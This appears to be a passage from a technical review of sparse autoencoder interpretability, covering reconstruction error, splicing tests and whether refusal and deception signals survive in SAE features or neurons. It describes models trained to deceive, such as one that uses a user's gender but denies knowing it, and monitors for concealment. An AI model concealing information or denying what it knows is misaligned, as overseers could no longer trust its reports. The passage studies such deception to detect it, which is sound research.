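The system card's examples show that some features can indicate concealment in a frontier model, but not how often the features miss it. When the researchers searched training transcripts, they reviewed only some of the transcripts that a feature had flagged, so this method would have missed any concealment that activated none of the chosen features. The card also doesn't compare the features with dense probes on these cases.

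### Testing whether deception survives splicing

None of the studies above replaced a model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction and then measured how often the model deceived. Tiwari and colleagues ablated SAE features and changed some of the false answers a model had been instructed to give, but their ablations also left the reconstruction error in place.

The models that Cywiński and colleagues built would suit a splicing test because researchers can measure two of their behaviours separately. The gender model uses the user's gender when it gives advice but denies knowing it when asked. If a spliced model still tailored its advice but stopped making this denial, the reconstruction would have preserved the information about gender but not the behaviour of concealing it. If both behaviours disappeared, the experimenter would need to check whether the model could still answer ordinary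 questions.

As with refusal, the SAE would also need to match the model. Researchers usually train these models to deceive after someone else has trained the SAE, so a model might become honest after splicing because the SAE was trained on an earlier version of it.

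## What does the reconstruction leave out, and can training recover it?

SAE errors fall in directions that models use, and about half of the typical error is predictable from the original activation, so the errors are not random noise. Several training methods shrink the error, but researchers have tested them almost entirely on ordinary text. No published study appears to have measured how much of a chat model's refusal or deception signal is in the error.

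### Are SAE errors worse than random ones?

In early 2024, Wes Gurnee compared SAE errors with random errors of the same size in GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that has no refusal training. Gurnee ran the model on 2 million tokens of text with an SAE's reconstruction in place of the residual stream at one layer. For comparison, Gurnee replaced each activation with a random point that was as far from the original as the reconstruction was. The measure was the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after the change:

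KL = Σ P(t) ln(P(t) / Q(t))

P(t) is the probability that the intact model gives to token t, Q(t) is the probability after the change, and the sum runs over all tokens. This is a stricter test than loss recovered, which depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next.

The reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, depending on the layer. The gap remained when Gurnee replaced the activation of a single token, so it did not come from errors adding up over the text. It also varied a lot between tokens, with many reconstructions changing the predictions about as much as a random point and many others changing them far more.

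Gurnee called these errors pathological, but the random errors used as a baseline affect the model too little for a fair comparison. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, point out that real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. A random error spreads evenly over all directions, so most of it falls in directions where activations hardly vary and a change has little effect.

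They built two more realistic baselines. One is the difference between two random vectors drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. The other is the difference between two real activations from elsewhere in the text. Neither subtracts the activation under test, because doing so has a large effect by itself. An earlier baseline in *Interim research report activation plateaus and sensitive directions* did subtract it, and a later note on that post reports less confidence in its results.

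Most of the gap disappeared against the new baselines. At layer 6, SAE errors changed the predictions about as much as realistic random errors of the same size, though the two matched less closely at some other layers.

This helps explain SAE errors but doesn't make them less harmful. In the earlier example, a random error of length 10 had a component of only about 0.17 along the refusal direction. If the error is instead distributed like real activations, and 1% of their variance lies along that direction, the typical component is 10 × √0.01 = 1, about six times as large.

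Random errors with the same size and covariance as the SAE's errors would also be a useful control for refusal. If a spliced chat model refused less often than the same model with these random errors, the SAE would be losing something that refusal specifically depends on. If both refused equally often, general damage would be enough to explain any drop in refusals. Nobody appears to have run this comparison.

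A list of features may also omit how the features fit together. In GPT-2, a small change to a real activation often has almost no effect on the output. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes artificial activations, built from SAE features with realistic statistics, that resembled real ones in some ways but lacked this stability.

### What the error contains

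Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much of the error follows a simple rule. They took public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and collected about 247,000 activations from general text. For each SAE, they fitted the matrix B that best predicts the error from the activation. Leaving out a constant, this splits the error into two parts:

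e = Bx + n

Bx is the linear error, and the remainder, n, is the nonlinear error. On held-out activations, Bx explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. The error's squared length was even more predictable, with a linear probe explaining 70% to 95% of its variance.

We would expect linear error to contain concepts that the SAE has not learned. If the activation's component along some direction carries a concept and the SAE has no feature for that direction, the whole component ends up in the error, and B can copy it directly from x.

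Linear error could also come from shrinkage. If every reconstruction had the right direction but were 10% too short, the error would be 0.1 times the activation, which B could predict perfectly. Engels and colleagues checked for this by comparing the direction of the predicted error with that of the activation. Pure shrinkage would give a cosine close to 1, but they found about 0.5.

As SAEs gained more features, the linear error shrank, but the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant at the middle layers of both Gemma models when the number of active features per token was about the same. It fell a little at some other layers. Larger SAEs also tended to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones. If these trends continue, adding features will never remove the nonlinear error. Letting more features be active at once does reduce it, but each token then takes more features to describe.

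The nonlinear part seems to contain fewer concepts that an SAE could learn. When Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part, 59% of the variance in the nonlinear error remained unexplained, compared with 54% in the linear error. The features for nonlinear error also scored about 5 percentage points lower on an automated interpretability test. These differences are modest, and the model uses both parts, since adding either one back to the reconstruction restored the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size.

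The figures are averages over ordinary text, so they don't show which part of the error would contain a missing refusal signal. If an SAE lacked features for the refusal direction, the missing signal should be mostly in the linear error, and a larger or better-trained SAE could recover it. If the signal were in the nonlinear error, a larger SAE would probably not help. Measuring how much of each type of error lies along the refusal direction on harmful prompts could distinguish the two cases.

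A signal can also be in the error at one layer and in a feature a few layers later. The post *What is the functional role of SAE errors* presents preliminary results on subject-verb agreement in Gemma 2 2B. Removing the reconstruction errors from the network of features responsible for the task destroyed performance, as it had in Pythia, but restoring a narrow group of features in somewhat later layers fully recovered it.

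One of the most important errors, at layer 17, strongly influenced a "plural subject" feature at layer 18. The post suggests that the errors contain half-finished features, which the model builds over several layers. The evidence is indirect, and linear probes on the error were inconclusive. If refusal works the same way, an SAE at one layer could miss a signal that the next layer's SAE captures clearly.

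### Why a safety signal might seem to be missing

When researchers cannot find a safety signal in the features, there are at least five possible explanations. Each predicts different results.

| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| The concept is too rare in the SAE's training text to earn a feature | Training on text that contains the concept produces features for it and improves the reconstruction. More text of the old kind does not. |
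| The SAE scatters the signal over many features | A probe on the reconstruction does as well as one on the raw activation. Sparse probes keep improving as they get more features. |
| The signal is in the reconstruction error | A probe on the reconstruction does worse than one on the raw activation, even with varied training data. Any behaviour that depends on the signal weakens after splicing. |
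| The model never had a single concept | Dense probes trained on one kind of example fail on others, and each kind has its own direction. |
| The features are sound, but the probe picks the wrong ones | With the same SAE, a better choice of features improves results on new data. |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. For example, a concept that is too rare in the training text to get its own feature will often end up in the reconstruction error. Rarity then explains why the signal is in the error, and training on text with more examples of the concept should recover it.

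The idea that SAEs miss signals that are rare in their training data has the best support for refusal, because SAEs trained on chats rebuild the refusal direction much better than SAEs trained on web text. Rarity explains less of the loss for harmful intent. Smith and colleagues added the probe's own prompts to the SAE's training data, but this did not clearly narrow the shortfall of the probe that used the SAE's reconstructions.

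The signal for harmful intent is scattered across features, which explains why single features detect it poorly while probes that use more features do much better. Training for reconstruction does little to make an SAE keep a signal in one feature. Delisle and Tan prove this for a simple case where all activations lie along one direction, v. Infinitely many SAEs reconstruct these activations perfectly, and two such SAEs can have features almost at right angles to each other.

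For example, suppose the activation has length 10 and points along the refusal direction v. An SAE could rebuild it from two features that each have a cosine of only 0.1 with v and whose other components point in opposite directions. If both features fire at 50, each contributes 5 along v and their other components cancel. The reconstruction is exact, but neither feature looks like refusal. Ablating one of them would leave an error of length 50, five times the length of the original activation. Real SAEs are unlikely to be this extreme, but the example shows that even a perfect reconstruction does not determine what the individual features mean.

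It is harder to show that a signal is only in the reconstruction error. A probe's failure on the features is not enough evidence, and *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (2026) likewise calls for a separate analysis before treating such a failure as lost information. A probe can also succeed on the error when the features hold the same information, as Bricken and colleagues found. However, Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) provide some behavioural evidence in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*. They found that behaviour suppressed by controlling chosen features could return, mainly through the reconstruction error.

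A more direct test would restore only part of the error. If r is the refusal direction, the experimenter would run the model on

x̂ + (r·e / ‖r‖²) r

which is the reconstruction plus the error's component along r. If a spliced model had stopped refusing and this restored its refusals, the lost signal would have been in that component. Adding a piece of the same length in another direction would serve as a control. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind.

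The most likely reason SAE features fail to capture deception is that it isn't a single concept. Dense probes trained on some kinds of lie failed badly on others even with access to the whole activation, so a better SAE would not have solved the problem. Refusal may be difficult partly for the same reason, since Joad and colleagues found different directions for different kinds of refusal.

Some probes clearly use poorly chosen features too, such as Kantamneni and colleagues' "living room" probe. But having a language model choose the features gave them only small gains, so better selection has not yet closed the gap.

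### Training on the model's predictions

Standard training rewards an SAE for reconstructing the activation, whether or not the model uses what is being reconstructed. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) proposed training the SAE to preserve the model's output instead. They insert the SAE into the model, keep the model's own weights fixed, and penalise the KL divergence between the model's predictions with the SAE and without it.

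They compared three SAEs at layer 6 of GPT-2 Small that had similar effects on the model's predictions.

| What training tries to match | Active features per token (L0) | Features in use | Added loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The model's predictions | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The predictions and the activations at later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

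The end-to-end SAEs needed at most about half as many active features as the standard SAEs. With equal numbers of active features, they added less than 45% as much loss. They took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train.

In principle, this kind of training could help a great deal with refusal. Take the earlier example in which refusal depends on 1% of the activation's squared length. Standard training barely penalises an SAE for dropping that 1%. But if the probability of starting a refusal falls from 0.95 to 0.05, the KL divergence on that token is at least

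0.95 ln(0.95 / 0.05) + 0.05 ln(0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 2.65 nats

That penalty is very large next to the average losses in the table. It arises only if the training text includes harmful requests and the model whose activations the SAE is trained on refuses them. Braun and colleagues used web text and models without refusal training, so their training did not push the SAEs to preserve refusal.

An SAE can also preserve a behaviour without preserving its cause. The SAE trained only on predictions produced later-layer activations that were much further from the originals, which suggests that the spliced model reached similar predictions through different computations. Such an SAE might preserve refusals by passing on a signal for "write an apology" while losing the information that the request was dangerous. The model would pass a splicing test, but a monitor for harmful intent would have little information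 to use. Training the SAE to match later activations as well, as in the last row of the table, reduces this risk.

There is no sign so far that end-to-end features are better for controlling a model. Lee and Heimersheim found that pushing GPT-2's activations along these features did not change its predictions more than pushing them along standard ones.

A method that needs less compute uses the model's predictions only at the end of training. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs normally, then minimized both squared error and KL divergence, weighted equally, over the last 25 million tokens. This reduced the added loss from splicing by 20% to 50%, about as much as full end-to-end training does.

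Karvonen's other experiments suggest that most of this gain comes from fixing one simple fault. A very small adjustment, a rank-2 update to each of the SAE's weight matrices, captured more than half of the benefit. Combining correction methods added almost nothing. Such a small adjustment could hardly add features for many rare concepts, so there is little reason to expect it to restore a missing refusal signal.

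The features did not become consistently more useful either. On the SAEBench tests, TopK SAEs got better at some tasks but worse at others, including unlearning, which means removing chosen knowledge from a model by editing features. Unlearning is the test closest to safety, though it doesn't measure refusal. When *ReSAE* replaced activations at several layers at once, its SAEs also preserved the model's predictions better than ordinary SAEs did, even though they explained less of the variance.

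### Training a second SAE on the error

If an SAE lacks features for a certain kind of text, one can keep it as it is and train another on what it misses. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, did this for chemistry, Russian text and United Nations debates. The second SAE reads the original activation x but learns to predict the first SAE's error on the chosen kind of text. Its output ê then goes on top of the first reconstruction:

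x ≈ x̂ + ê

*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a more general version, in which each SAE in a chain learns what the previous ones left out.

Koriagin and colleagues gave each second SAE only 1,024 features, with about five active per token. The table shows the results for Qwen 2.5 7B.

| Text | Explained variance, first SAE | With second SAE | Prediction loss, first SAE | With second SAE |
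|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57.1% | 71.6% | 0.935 | 0.767 |
| Russian | 45.5% | 72.5% | 4.716 | 2.060 |
| UN debates | 69.3% | 77.4% | 2.464 | 2.279 |

The second SAE explained about a quarter to a half of the variance that the first missed. Scores on general text changed by less than 1%. Fine-tuning the whole SAE on the debates explained more of their variance (85.0%), but its score on general text fell from about 72% to 51.5%.

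That difference would matter for a safety monitor, because whether a request is harmful depends on its ordinary content, such as which chemical the user names and what they want to do with it. An SAE that became good at representing refusals but bad at representing chemistry might leave out the details that make a request dangerous.

Koriagin and colleagues did not include harmful requests or refusals among their domains. Training a second SAE for these would be harder in one respect, because each of theirs was trained on a billion tokens of text, while public collections of harmful prompts usually contain thousands of examples. But refusal may need only a few new features. A good test would train a second SAE on the errors that a chat model's SAE makes on harmful requests and on harmless ones that sound similar, then measure how often the model refuses with x̂ alone and with x̂ + ê.

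### Nested features and safety data

Matryoshka SAEs address a different problem, which is that an ordinary SAE with many features often splits a broad concept into narrow ones, such as a separate feature for each type of threat. Matryoshka training requires the first few features to reconstruct the activations reasonably well by themselves, then a larger group that includes them, and so on. This encourages the SAE to keep some broad features, which could help if a signal for harmful intent is scattered across narrow ones.

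Matryoshka SAEs and other recent designs help less when a signal is in the error than when it is in the features. According to *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, they have made features easier to interpret but have not helped to explain the error. No published study appears to have tested whether a chat model keeps refusing when it runs on a Matryoshka SAE's reconstruction.

The most direct remedy for rarity is to train the SAE on safety data. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) did this in *SAFER* for reward models, which score a chat model's answers during its training. They built reward models from Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, trained an SAE on 100 million tokens of web text, and then fine-tuned the SAE on pairs of preferred and rejected answers from two safety datasets.

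To find safety features, they compared how active each feature was on the two kinds of answer:

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

Here h⁺ is the feature's total activity on preferred answers, h⁻ is its total on rejected ones, and C is a constant that stops nearly inactive features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated the top features for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32 that received the highest rating. On a sample of 500 features, GPT-4o's ratings matched those of human judges more than 80% of the time.

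The features helped identify influential training examples. Shi and colleagues used them to pick the pairs that most strongly favoured safe answers, swapped the labels on a small share of these pairs, and trained new reward models on the altered data. The new models were much worse at judging safety but hardly any worse at judging ordinary chat. Removing the pairs that scored lowest on safety improved the models' safety judgements.

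This shows that the SAE had features closely related to safety, but not that fine-tuning on safety data created them, because the main comparison was between the top-scoring features and random ones from the same SAE. Reward models are also a favourable case, since their training directly teaches them to tell safe answers from unsafe ones. They produce scores instead of answers, so the experiment cannot show whether a chat model would keep refusing after splicing.

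### Going back to neurons

Another way to avoid reconstruction error is to do without SAEs. Each layer of a transformer contains a block of neurons, and the block's output is a sum over them:

output = Σ a_j w_j + b

Here a_j is the activation of neuron j, w_j is the direction it writes to the residual stream, and b is a constant. The equation has the same form as an SAE's decoder, but it is exact because the neurons are part of the model. Researchers turned to SAEs largely because single neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things.

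Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged that view in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata argues that many apparently unrelated responses have something in common. For example, one neuron in an image model was famous for responding to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, but it seems to detect pointed shapes.

The essay, quoted at length in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main function. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. In GPT-2 XL, an older model, Cammarata put the figure at about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons, as Hindustan Times reports in *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Cammarata had interpreted only 1.7% of that model's neurons in 2023, but thezvi notes that the earlier and later figures are not directly comparable.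 Anthropic researchers also returned to neurons in a November 2026 post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks Cammarata's definition of a neuron with one meaning is too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Nanda also worries that neurons may matter in combination. A neuron for pointed objects could be harmless by itself but part of a dangerous plan when another neuron is also active.

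This objection applies to refusal. A neuron may mainly detect chemical names but also slightly help the model recognise dangerous requests. If a thousand neurons each contribute a little like this, labels for their main functions could all be correct and still miss the refusal signal.

The sum over neurons above also leaves out what attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens, writes to the residual stream.

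Even within the neuron blocks, the exact account requires all the neurons, and GPT-2 XL has 307,200 of them. Anyone who keeps only the k most relevant ones again leaves something out:

remainder = Σ a_j w_j, over all the neurons not kept

Unlike an SAE's reconstruction error, this remainder consists of neurons that researchers can examine individually, but it can still contain most of what a behaviour depends on. To test whether a few neurons are enough for refusal, researchers therefore need to keep those neurons at their normal activations and set the others to their average activations, as they would when testing a set of features.
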